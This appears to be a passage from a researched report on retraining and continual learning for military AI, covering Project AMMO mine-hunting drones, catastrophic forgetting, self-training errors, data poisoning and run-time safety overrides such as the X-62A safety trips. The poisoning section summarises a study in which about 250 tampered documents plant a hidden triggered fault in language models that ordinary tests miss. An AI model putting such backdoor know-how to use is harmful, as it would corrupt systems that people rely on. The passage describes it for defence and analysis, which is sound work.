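Next, testers run the current model and the new version on the same withheld data. Suppose the current model finds 15 of the 20 mines and the new version finds 18, including four that the current model missed, but misses one that the current model found. The improvement could be due to chance, because if the two versions were equally good, five disagreements would split at least four to one in the new version's favour about 19% of the time. Testers also run the new version on the archive of sandy pictures to check for new mistakes.

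Someone must decide in advance what result is good enough. The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, a 2026 competition for clearing mines from narrow waters with strong currents, listed a preferred probability of classification of at least 60%. That may be reasonable for a prototype in very difficult water, but it would be far too low for declaring a channel clear.

If the new version passes and the responsible officials approve it under the rules for changed models, technicians install it on the vehicles. They often convert the model to run on a small computer, for instance by rounding its weights to fewer digits. This can change some of the model's answers, so testers should test the converted version.

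Engineers start monitoring the model once the vehicles return to service. As Naveed and colleagues explain, the right answers are often unavailable in use, so engineers track changes in the inputs and outputs instead of measuring accuracy. A run of unusually dark pictures or a sudden fall in the number of alarms might trigger an alert. This works fairly well for a new seabed but badly for deception. If an enemy designs a mine to look like a common boulder, the model misses every one, but the monitor raises no alert because the pictures and the number of alarms look normal.

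If the new version does badly, the crew can go back to the old one within minutes, provided the vehicle still carries a copy. Rollback restores the old version's behaviour but not its original accuracy, so in the rocky strait the crew would again find only 75% of mines, though they would at least know that figure.

### Project AMMO

The US Navy's best-known attempt to speed up this process is Project AMMO, which keeps the models on its mine-hunting underwater drones up to date. The Navy and DIU started it in 2022 because the existing models adapted slowly to changes in the water and in enemy tactics. DIU chose five companies from 30 proposals. Edwards reported in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* that the five companies supplied tools for tracking versions, monitoring performance and sending out updates, while Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and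 the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were among those building the recognition models. One of the five, Domino Data Lab, connected the others' tools.

Before the project, an update took about six months, and retraining was probably a small part of that. According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), the Navy had tied software updates to hardware maintenance, so a finished model could sit ashore until a vehicle came in for service. The project separated the two. When a drone surfaces, crews can now send it a new model remotely, without lifting it out of the water.

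The Navy tried the new process in an exercise in autumn 2023. According to Commander Eli Ford of the programme office, crews collected sensor data, engineers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated versions. DIU announced the result on 17 June 2024. Verdict (2024) reported that update time fell from six months to a few days, and Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported a 97% reduction. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that updates took less than one week.

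Domino Data Lab (2024) published a slower figure of two weeks on the day of DIU's announcement, along with a separate figure for retraining. Its later customer story, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, has nearly the same sentence but with six days instead of two weeks.

| Who gave the figure | Updating or deploying a model | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|
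| DIU's announcement, June 2024 | Six months to a few days | No separate figure |
| Ksiazek of DIU, 2024 | Six months to under a week | No separate figure |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Six months to two weeks | 12 months to two weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, later | Six months to six days | 12 months to six days |

DIU's 97% cut from six months leaves about five and a half days, which agrees with Domino's later deployment figure but not with its earlier one of two weeks, a 92% cut. The process may have become faster after Domino wrote its first release, or the company may have counted different steps. Domino also gives a 12-month starting point that doesn't appear in DIU's figures. Two other vendors repeat the official numbers (Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* gives the percentage, and Latent AI gives "a few days"), but both worked on the same project, so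 this is weak confirmation. The safest reading is that update time fell from about six months to roughly a week in at least one exercise.

All these figures measure time, not recall or false-alarm rates before and after an update, so they can't show whether retraining restored the models' accuracy. It is also unclear whether the few days include labelling. Campbell told Bloomberg that the AI had halved the time needed to search for mines, and that missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. These gains could come mostly from using any model to search the pictures, even one that the Navy rarely updates. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force used the system, said the Navy could update its models quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance", but he gave no figures to support this.

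The Navy was satisfied enough to keep funding the work. Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 to continue it and extend it beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*. Press reports valued the next contract, in April 2026, at up to $100 million. The official record, the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), lists $16.6 million for the first year and about $99.7 million only if the Navy takes up all four one-year options. It sets no target for update time and doesn't name AMMO.

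By then the Navy was looking for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) quotes Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, as saying that drones with models trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for the strait "in a week rather than a year". This was the seller's prediction, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The prediction also depends on having images of Iranian mines to train on. If the Navy already had sonar images of captured mines or good copies, a week seems believable. If it had to search the strait for its first examples, retraining could not begin until it found them.

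### Striveworks and the 24-hour target

In April 2026 a Texas software company, Striveworks (2026), announced that it had shown the Navy an AI system that works on several vessels at once and stays accurate as conditions change at sea. Its software, Chariot, continuously takes in new data and delivers retrained models in a time "measured in hours". The models identify and track targets and use a single camera to estimate their distance, so a vessel can avoid revealing itself with radar. The company also moved models between different vessels and sensors.

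Its chief executive, Jim Rebesco, told Burgess in *Striveworks Demonstrates Ability to Update AI Continuously at Sea* that the company usually aimed to have an updated model fully tested and validated within 24 hours, and that most updates took much less time. The 24-hour figure is the vendor's account of its own target, and it's not clear that it comes from the Navy demonstration, because Rebesco had just been discussing another military customer.

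The company's announcement and the interview give no accuracy figures from before or after an update. They also leave out how many vessels took part, when and where they sailed, how many updates they received and what test data the company used. Without a fixed model on the same vessels for comparison, even steady accuracy would be weak evidence that the updates helped, because conditions may not have changed enough to make a fixed model less accurate.

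A team can test a model in 24 hours, but mostly on stored pictures. If a crew can run 20 physical trials a day, as in the earlier example of a mine-hunting vehicle, a perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the model misses fewer than about 14% of targets. Rebesco's assurance that "you know exactly what the performance is" can therefore hold only for conditions where the company already has plenty of labelled data.

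### How often should a navy retrain?

A simple calculation shows when faster updates are worth having. Suppose each new version starts at full accuracy and then loses d percentage points a week. If the navy replaces it every T weeks, the loss grows from zero to d × T and averages half of that. Each update also has a cost, c, which includes analysts' time, time at sea and the risk of a bad version. To put both on one scale, the navy expresses c in point-weeks, where one point-week is the harm from being one percentage point less accurate for one week. Then:

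cost per week = c/T + d × T/2

Updating rarely makes the second term large, and updating constantly makes the first term large. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where c/T² = d/2, which gives:

T = √(2c/d)

With d = 1 and c = 8, the best interval is four weeks, and the total burden is equivalent to being four points less accurate all the time. If better tools cut c to 0.5, the best interval falls to one week and the total burden to one point. The interval is only four times shorter, although c is 16 times smaller, because the best interval is proportional to the square root of c.

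| Points lost per week (d) | Best interval and weekly cost if c = 8 | Best interval and weekly cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 weeks, 1.3 points | 3 weeks, 0.3 points |
| 1 | 4 weeks, 4 points | 1 week, 1 point |
| 10 | 9 days, 12.6 points | 2 days, 3.2 points |

The bottom row is close to Patt's figures for Excalibur, which lost 64 points in six weeks. At that rate, easy updates are very valuable. They save one point in the top row, which might describe a harbour that changes only with the seasons.

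The formula leaves out delay. If a new version takes L weeks to reach the vehicles, its training data is L weeks old when it arrives, so the version starts d × L points below full accuracy. This adds d × L to the weekly cost without changing the best interval. With d = 1, a six-month delay lowers accuracy by 26 points, and a six-day delay lowers it by less than one. AMMO's published figures are mostly about this delay, so the project could have been worthwhile even if each update still needed as much work as before.

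It also assumes that accuracy declines steadily, when it may instead drop by 20 points on the day a vehicle moves from sand to rock and then stay level. In that case, the navy would do better to retrain when it learns of a move, or switch to a model already trained for rock, than to retrain on a regular schedule.

Skipping tests to reduce c can easily increase it instead. Suppose c is 2 point-weeks for a properly tested update, so that with d = 1 the best interval is two weeks and the weekly loss is two points. Without the tests, the update itself takes only 0.5 point-weeks, but one version in ten turns out to be 20 points worse and stays in use for two weeks. These failures add an average of 4 point-weeks per update, which brings c to 4.5. The navy's best interval then rises to three weeks and its weekly loss to three points.

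### Labels and test mines set the pace

Training is seldom the slow step. At RIMPAC, operators retrained the submarine classifier in minutes (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Cutting training from five hours to five minutes would shorten a six-day cycle by about 3%.

Labelling takes longer, though a navy can speed it up with more analysts. The 28 hours of work on the strait would take one person about four working days, or four people one day. Better sensors can add to the work by collecting more sound for somebody to identify. The system at RIMPAC lets a crew follow eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026). Extra analysts can't label a new kind of mine until a vehicle has found one.

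Testing is harder to speed up, because the new version must be tested in the new conditions. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of mines in the rocky strait, testers need 59 trials without a miss, which take about three days at 20 a day. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, they need 299 trials without a miss, which take 15 days, longer than AMMO's whole cycle. A navy that updates every week can check each version against its archive in an afternoon, but it will have weaker evidence about the new seabed than it had about the old one.

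Navies can do part of this work in advance. They can lay dummy mines on several kinds of seabed, image them in different seasons and from different heights, and withhold some of the images from the developers for testing. When vehicles move to a similar seabed, labelled training and test data will be ready on the first day. This preparation won't cover an enemy's newly invented mine, for which the retraining cycle can't start until somebody finds an example.

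## What can go wrong when a model keeps learning in service?

A mine-hunting vehicle that updated its own weights might adjust to a rocky strait on its first afternoon there, without waiting for engineers ashore to label its data, train a new version and send it back. But people also use that wait to correct labels, add older data and compare the new version with the old one. A vehicle that learns by itself would lose most of these checks, and much of the test evidence for the model it left port with would no longer apply.

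### How training on boulders can erase a mine

Catastrophic forgetting follows directly from how training works. Each step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. Older tasks depend on the same weights, so these changes can make the model worse at them, and nothing in the calculation corrects for this if the current examples include none from those tasks.

A model with two weights can show this. It multiplies the strength of a contact's shadow by the first weight and the strength of its echo by the second, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above 0.5. After training on sand, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A mine has a full shadow and a full echo (1 and 1), so it scores 1. In the rocky strait, the vehicle meets boulders with a full shadow but hardly any echo (1 and 0). They should score 0, but they score 0.7 and raise a false alarm.

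Suppose the vehicle now trains only on boulders, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step cuts the first weight by a tenth. The second weight doesn't change, because a boulder has no echo for it to multiply. After four steps a boulder scores 0.46 and the false alarms stop, while a mine still scores 0.76. After twelve steps the mine's score is just below 0.5, and the model misses it.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have given the right answer for both objects, so the model could have done both tasks. Training on boulders alone could not find those weights, because no boulder example would raise the second weight. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyzes the extreme case theoretically. If training on new text runs to completion without any remedy for forgetting, the new text alone determines what the model knows, and the earlier knowledge is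 lost.

### Replay, penalties and separate parts

Bidaki and colleagues sort the methods in their review into three families. The simplest is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. In the two-weight model, training on equal numbers of mines and boulders gives weights of 0 and 1, which solve the problem completely.

Replay requires keeping the old data, and a vehicle that learns at sea has to carry some of it, where an enemy could capture it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a toy experiment in which the model generated its own replay data instead of using stored examples, and forgot nothing. Replay also repeats outdated labels, such as "harmless" for oil drums that an enemy now fills with explosives.

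The second family penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Its best-known member, elastic weight consolidation, makes training minimise this quantity:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the error on the new data. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the old training, so the bracket measures how far the weight has moved. Squaring it makes one large move cost more than several small ones. F_i is the weight's importance to the old task. To estimate it, engineers run old examples through the model and average the squared slope of the log-probability of the answer with respect to that weight. Σ adds up the results for all weights, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the new error. (The 2 only makes the slope tidier.)

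In the mine example, both weights matter equally to the old task, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training settles at weights of 0.35 and 0.3. The mine scores 0.65 and the boulder 0.35, both on the correct side of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the mine's score drops to 0.36 and the model misses it. With λ = 9, the boulder's score stays at 0.63 and the false alarms continue. The model classifies both objects correctly only when λ is between about 0.4 and 2.5. Training never reaches the perfect solution, because the penalty treats each weight separately. The mine's score depends on the sum of the two weights, so a rise in the second could make up for a fall in the first, but the penalty discourages both changes.

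Methods in the third family give each new task some weights of its own and freeze the ones that earlier tasks use. Freezing weights prevents forgetting, but a network of fixed size eventually runs out of free ones, and many of these methods require the current task to be identified. Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) found in *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification* that forgetting happened mainly in the last layers. They froze the layers that turn sound into useful features, trained only a classifier that grew with each task, and saw little or no forgetting. Lockheed Martin's sonar updates at RIMPAC used compact classifiers on top of a larger model, which seems to be a similar structure. But frozen features may leave out whatever distinguishes a really new kind of submarine.

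### How well the remedies work

The most relevant experiment was funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) compares 18 methods of training a network on 54 kinds of radar waveform, presented in ten successive groups. In the strictest version, the network saw each new example only once, as it might when intercepted signals arrive too fast to store. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over all the waveforms after the last group.

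| Method | Network is told which group a signal belongs to | One classifier for all 54 waveforms |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| Weight penalty | 51.3% | 0.4% |
| Separate parts (PackNet) | 51.4% | Cannot be used |
| Replay | 59.1% | 33.1% |
| Best combination of methods | 66.2% | 41.1% |
| Training on all data so far | 68.1% | 69.8% |

A ship wouldn't know which group an enemy radar belongs to, so the right-hand column is closer to what it would face. The weight penalty was useless there because it protected the old weights but could not stop new waveforms from displacing old ones in the shared list of answers. Replay did much better, even though the network kept only 5,120 old examples, about 1% of the training data. Storing three times as many did not improve plain replay.

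The bottom row shows what is essentially periodic retraining with a complete archive, which beat the best continual method by almost 29 points. Training the network on each group's data five times narrowed the gap only to 24 points. This is strong evidence for retraining ashore where a navy can do it, although the signals were synthetic. Rabie and colleagues also made the task easier than real service by labeling every new example correctly and telling the network when a new group began.

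Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, started with a simulated robot that completed 59.8% of 500 attempts at ten handling tasks. When they trained it further using only new demonstrations of five tasks it did badly, its overall success rate fell to 28.4%. Even on those five tasks, its success rate fell from 32% to 0.4%, probably because the demonstrations began partway through a task and covered only a narrow range of situations.

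A weight penalty brought the overall rate to 61.4%, and learning much more slowly brought it to 62.8%. Both methods mostly preserved the old skills without adding many new ones. Replaying all the old data brought the rate to 72.4%. When the researchers replayed old data only for the five weak tasks, the robot got worse at the other five, so a navy that wants its model to keep finding mines on sand has to keep including data from sand in the replay.

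*Layers Matter* (2026) reports that replay worked better than the weight penalty on larger image networks, but the penalty worked better on a small network trained from scratch. A small underwater vehicle may well carry a small network, so its developers would have to test both methods.

Periodic retraining can also make a model forget what it learned earlier if engineers train it only on the latest data. But they can guard against this better than with a model that learns in service, because they can keep the whole archive ashore and run regression tests before anyone uses the new version.

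### Training on the model's own answers

All these remedies assume the new labels are right. Underwater, there is usually nobody to supply them, so a vehicle that keeps learning has to treat some of its own predictions as correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that this can reinforce wrong predictions, an effect known as confirmation bias.

Suppose a simple model gives each contact a number for the strength of its echo and calls everything above a dividing line a mine. The line starts at 5. A new bay contains 20 harmless objects, which all read 3, and five mines, which read 4, 6, 7, 10 and 16. The model finds four of the mines and labels the one with the weakest echo harmless. It then updates itself by moving the line to halfway between the average reading of the contacts it called mines and the average reading of those it called harmless.

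| | Dividing line | Mines found |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 5.0 | 4 of 5 |
| After one update | 6.4 | 3 of 5 |
| After two updates | 7.1 | 2 of 5 |
| After three updates | 8.2 | 2 of 5 |

The strong echoes raise the line, and each mine that falls below it becomes another example of a harmless object. If a diver had labelled all 25 contacts correctly, the line would have moved to 5.8 and the model would have kept finding four mines. The crew would have trouble noticing the decline, because every alarm is still a real mine and the two groups look further apart after each update.

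Learning from unlabelled data can still work well when the model starts out mostly right. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested models on long streams of photographs whose flaws, such as noise and blur, gradually changed. On the easiest stream, an unchanged model was 54.9% accurate, and the best existing self-training method raised this to 66.2%. On the hardest stream, the unchanged model was 14.8% accurate, and the same method lowered this to 11.0% on average, with large differences between runs. Another method lowered it to 1.2%. A navy would want on-board learning most in unfamiliar water, where the model makes the most mistakes, and these results suggest that such learning is also least safe there.

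The best simple remedy is to reset the model regularly to its original weights. With these resets, the method that had fallen to 1.2% reached 23.3% on the hardest stream, well above the unchanged model. Each reset removes errors but also discards anything useful the model has learned since the last one.

Slower learning also helps. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) found that self-training models tend to use fewer and fewer of the available answers. In one set-up, the average error was 86.8% when the model learned fast and 47.5% when it learned slowly. They brought the fast learner's error down to 48.1% by keeping the proportions of its recent answers close to a chosen mix. To use this method for mine detection, somebody would have to choose that mix without knowing how many mines the enemy had laid.

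Another defence is to stop a model's errors from affecting its later training data. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, studied language models that trained on text they had written, which made them worse at predicting human-written text. Having a frozen copy write the training text instead removed over 98% of the damage in the two models tested. A vehicle could likewise take its labels from the approved model it left port with. The labels would still contain errors, but these would not grow from one update to the next.

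Luo and colleagues also replaced about a third of the model's self-written text with human-written text. This removed about 94% of the harm when the human text was spread evenly, but only about 40% when it came in a few large blocks. If sonar models behave similarly, divers should check a few contacts at a time throughout a search instead of checking them all at the end.

A vehicle can also request human help when its confidence is low. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) studied an industrial robot that did this while learning to classify objects from human demonstrations. However, a submerged vehicle can seldom contact anyone, and it would not request help with a mine that it had classified as a boulder with high confidence.

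Some tasks provide the right answer without a person's help. A model that predicts where a ship will be in a minute can check its prediction against the radar a minute later. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reliable feedback can achieve. A language model had to follow a set of rules while an opposing model, which adapted as the first improved, tried to persuade it to break them. An automatic checker judged every reply. The unadapted model followed the rules in 27.2% of cases, and the best version that updated its weights did so in 75.2%. Adding earlier examples to the prompt without changing the weights gave 24.1%. This is probably the best recent evidence for learning in service, but a mine search has no checker that reports the mines the model missed.

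Periodic retraining can also suffer from wrong labels, because analysts can mistake a mine for a boulder and may accept the model's own labels to save time. But they have days to send a diver to check doubtful contacts before the error reaches the next version.

### Data that the enemy supplies

An opponent can deliberately teach a model the wrong thing. An opponent who controls part of the seabed, the airwaves or the traffic in a strait also controls some of the data a learning system trains on. Jamming already misleads a very simple adaptive system in this way when it slowly raises a radar's detection threshold.

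An enemy could also mislead the model with labels that are correct when the model learns them. It could leave harmless objects of a certain shape where vehicles will find them, let divers confirm that they are harmless, and later lay real mines of the same shape. More careful labelling would not prevent this, but limiting each area to a small part of the training data would make it harder.

A small amount of tampered data can plant a hidden fault in a model, even when mixed with a lot of good data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested this on language models of four sizes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 tampered documents were enough for every model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One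 hundred were not enough. For the largest model, the tampered text made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The fault appeared only in response to a particular signal, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar fault. The planted behaviour was simple, and the figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to sonar. But the number of tampered examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so a navy can't protect a model just by collecting more good data.

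Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied the mathematical limits of defending continual learning that penalises weight changes. If an enemy tampers with a steady share of the learning tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no such method can guarantee that the model will settle on the right answer, because the tampering looks the same as a real change in conditions. This is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that every attack succeeds. If the enemy can tamper only a limited number of times, a defender can regain the guarantee by comparing successive updates and rejecting suspicious ones, but an enemy that a fleet meets every week is likely to keep trying.

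Governments have begun to treat training data as a security concern. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from American and allied agencies, covers data used to train and operate AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*, the sheet's three main risks are tampered data from suppliers, deliberate poisoning and drift. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review the sheet. Secure storage and records of where data came from can stop someone from altering a file, but they can't show that an object on the seabed was put there to mislead.

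Periodic retraining carries all of these risks too. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they made smaller adjustments to finished models, which is how many teams would retrain. But with periodic retraining, an enemy has to get tampered data past the people who assemble the next training set, and they can compare one vehicle's contacts with another's. A model that learns on board may have changed before anyone sees the data.

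### Ten vehicles, ten models

The risks described so far apply to a single model, but a navy would operate many. As vehicles learn separately, test results for one become less and less useful for predicting how the others will behave.

Copies of a model may diverge even if they start under identical conditions. Amar and Lindenbaum ran their fast-learning set-up three times, and two of the runs collapsed. Luo and colleagues likewise found that a few runs accounted for most of the large failures. Neither experiment involved a fleet, but both suggest that most of a navy's vehicles might do well while a few fail badly.

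That pattern is hard to catch by sampling. Suppose that after a month eight vehicles find 96% of mines and two find only 60%. The fleet average is about 89%, but no vehicle performs at that level, and whether a ship can trust a cleared channel would depend on which vehicle searched it. If testers pick three vehicles at random, there is a 47% chance that all three are good. To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad vehicle, they would have to test eight of the ten, so they might as well test them all.

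Differences between copies have an advantage, because a decoy that fools one vehicle may not fool the next. But a navy can get the same variety by searching a channel with two different fixed models, and it then knows how well each performs.

The best remedy for divergence is to retrain a single model on the contacts from every vehicle and send it to them all. Engineers can also average the weights of the separate copies, which avoids sending large amounts of data, but the result is another new model that needs testing. Periodic retraining still causes mild divergence, because vehicles away from port may run an older version for a while. The navy then has two or three numbered versions in use, each with its own test report.

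### Crews who know last month's model

Operators learn a system's strengths and weaknesses. After some weeks with a sonar model, they know that it is reliable on sand and poor in mud, and they divide their time accordingly. An update can make this knowledge wrong even when it improves the model.

Suppose half the mines lie in sand and half in mud. The old model finds 90% in sand and 70% in mud, and the operators, who know this, look again at everything in mud and catch 80% of what the model missed there. The model then learns from a month in muddy water. It now finds 90% in mud, but only 80% in sand. (These figures are invented.)

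| | Model alone | With operators checking mud | With operators checking sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 92% | 84% |
| After learning | 85% | 89% | 93% |

The model has improved by five points, but the crew and model together perform three points worse because the crew is still checking mud. If somebody told the crew to check sand instead, the combined result would be better than before.

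Gagan Bansal and colleagues described this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiments, an update that made an AI system more accurate could make the person and the system perform worse as a team if it introduced errors where the person had learned to rely on the system. They proposed measuring how many of the old version's correct answers the new version keeps, and training new versions to keep more of them. Regression tests already produce most of the data for this measure.

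With periodic retraining, an instructor can show operators the contacts on which the old and new versions disagree, which might take half an hour per release. Frequent releases make this less effective, since a crew that receives a new model every week may stop reading the notes. A model that learns during the mission has no separate releases for an instructor to explain, and a sailor who changes ships would have to learn how a different copy behaves. A model can also become worse at one task without its operators knowing, much as the sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their identification equipment had failed.

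Operators can misjudge a fixed model too, because what they learned about it in a sandy bay may not hold over a rocky seabed. But they can at least find out how it behaves over rock from earlier tests or from another ship that has used the same version there.

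## Can a model learn in service and stay within safe limits?

Engineers have good methods for keeping a vehicle from flying too low or leaving its assigned area, even if a learning model steers it, because a small fixed program can override the model. They have no comparable way to keep a learning model from mistaking a mine for a boulder. Researchers have proposed addressing this by checking new weights before using them, or by letting only a small part of the system learn. Tests of these proposals have so far been small or involved tasks unlike target recognition.

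### A Navy design for watching the flight deck

A carrier's crew has to know where every aircraft on deck is. Goodman and colleagues at the Navy's aviation laboratory in Lakehurst, New Jersey, designed a framework that would let a camera-based tracking system keep learning as conditions on deck change.

Several small image classifiers, called experts, classify each picture. They have the same structure but were trained on different data. Each expert gives an answer and a set of trust scores. Some scores come from the classifier itself, such as the gap between its two most likely answers. Others compare the new picture with the expert's training pictures, for example by checking whether the most similar ones have the label the expert chose. A separate network, the manager, uses these scores to weigh the answers and choose the final one. Its training included pictures on which no expert should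 be trusted, so it can also reject every answer and request retraining.

The shift detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on daylight pictures should rebuild them well and night pictures badly, so a large rebuilding error is a sign of distribution shift.

Live pictures have no labels, so a run-time monitor uses the trust scores instead of accuracy. It compares the scores with required levels and checks for catastrophic forgetting with a stored test set. It can alert the crew, start retraining or shut the system down.

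The retraining component groups pictures that the manager was unsure about and adds confidently labelled ones to the experts' training data. Each expert has an active set of weights, which keeps learning, and a reserved set. The software copies the active weights over the reserved ones only if three conditions hold:

- A human supervisor approves, or someone has switched off the approval requirement.
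- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and someone has set the system to maximise performance.

With human approval switched on, this is a fast form of periodic retraining, and the supervisor can ask for more tests. If approval is switched off, it is continual learning, and safety depends on the automatic check against the standards. That check can catch forgetting, because the monitor has labelled examples of old conditions. It is much weaker in new conditions, where the monitor can use only trust scores, because a model that is confidently wrong may well score high.

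A flight deck is probably a better place to try learning in service than the seabed. Deck crews already keep track of where each aircraft stands, so they could correct the model within minutes. A supervisor can also be near the computer.

### Rotated digits

Goodman and colleagues tested the design on small pictures of digits, not pictures of a deck. They rotated the digits and added noise to imitate changing conditions.

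For the shift detector, they trained autoencoders on four ranges of rotation angles and tested them on digits rotated by 0 to 100 degrees, averaging ten runs for each range. The reconstruction error was higher outside the training range and tended to grow with the distance from it. They reported this as a correlation and gave no false-alarm rate, so a crew couldn't tell how often the detector would interrupt them unnecessarily.

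They then trained one expert on 80 pictures of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, with 20 more for validation, and tested it on 1,000. The expert was 100% accurate on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. Eighty pictures are very few for learning to recognize handwritten digits, so the perfect score suggests that the test digits closely resembled the training digits. Both sets may even have been rotated copies of the same originals.

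The retraining tests started with experts trained on rotations of 0 to 20 degrees, and each result is an average of three runs. When the angle increased by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference, whether the software replaced old training data quickly or slowly. On data the researchers described as slowly changing, retraining with quick replacement kept the system useful well beyond its original range. With slow replacement or no retraining, the monitor raised a low-confidence alert partway through.

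The speed of change may explain the difference, but the "slowly changing" data moved by 5 to 20 degrees per step, which is not clearly slower than 10 degrees. If speed is the reason, the design would help most with gradual changes such as the seasons and least with a sudden change in enemy tactics.

The framework has two more parts, which the researchers did not test. A predictor would generate pictures that the system is likely to encounter and simulate its performance on them. A certifier would use the results to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements. An official who must approve the system before the ship sails would need these parts most. Goodman and colleagues planned to test both, and to move on to pictures that imitate the view from carriers' television cameras. They offered no mathematical guarantee for any part of the framework.

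### A fixed program that can take over

With run-time assurance, engineers limit what a learned model can do instead of trying to make the model itself reliable. Zheng and colleagues recommend a version called the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally steers the vehicle while a monitor checks for danger. If the vehicle comes too close to a limit, a simple, verified controller takes over.

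The simple controller needs room to work, so it has to take over before the vehicle reaches the limit. Take the earlier example of an underwater vehicle that must stay two metres above the seabed, and suppose that it can slow its descent by 0.125 metres per second every second. The depth it needs to stop descending is:

stopping depth = (rate of descent)² ÷ (2 × 0.125)

At half a metre per second, the vehicle needs one metre, so the simple controller must take over three metres above the seabed. At one metre per second, the vehicle needs four metres, so the simple controller must take over at six. Updates to the learned controller don't change these distances.

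The best-known military example is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Machine-learned agents first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights by September 2023, when the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. In the mock dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

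The team could make so many changes partly because it left the aircraft's safety system unchanged. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told the outlet that every test had been classed as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. A learned controller that does well in simulation can therefore still behave unexpectedly in the air, which is a good reason to have the safety trips.

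Safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler, who does not say how often automatic safeguards tripped. The flights are also weak evidence about continual learning, because nothing in the Air Force's account suggests that the agents updated their own weights in the air. The programme looks more like very fast periodic retraining protected by a fixed safety system. DARPA has since extended the approach to F-16s from the ordinary fleet, in which a pilot can switch between human and AI control while the jet's core software stays unchanged (DARPA 2026, July announcement).

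Engineers have also planned tests with several layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the safety of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft back into formation. A run-time assurance program would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its test area, with safety trips and a human pilot as further protection. The plan included testing the assurance program with a scripted controller instead of the network, which would help engineers tell a fault in the program from a fault in the network.

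### Fourteen tests with a pilot trying to break the limits

A safety trip takes control away all at once, which interrupts the mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Their software, Guardrails, keeps calculating what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit during that imagined turn determines how much control the software takes:

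command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The number β sets how early the software steps in. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup turn would have 5% of the control at a margin of 300 feet, 37% at 100 feet, 90% at 10 feet and 100% at zero.

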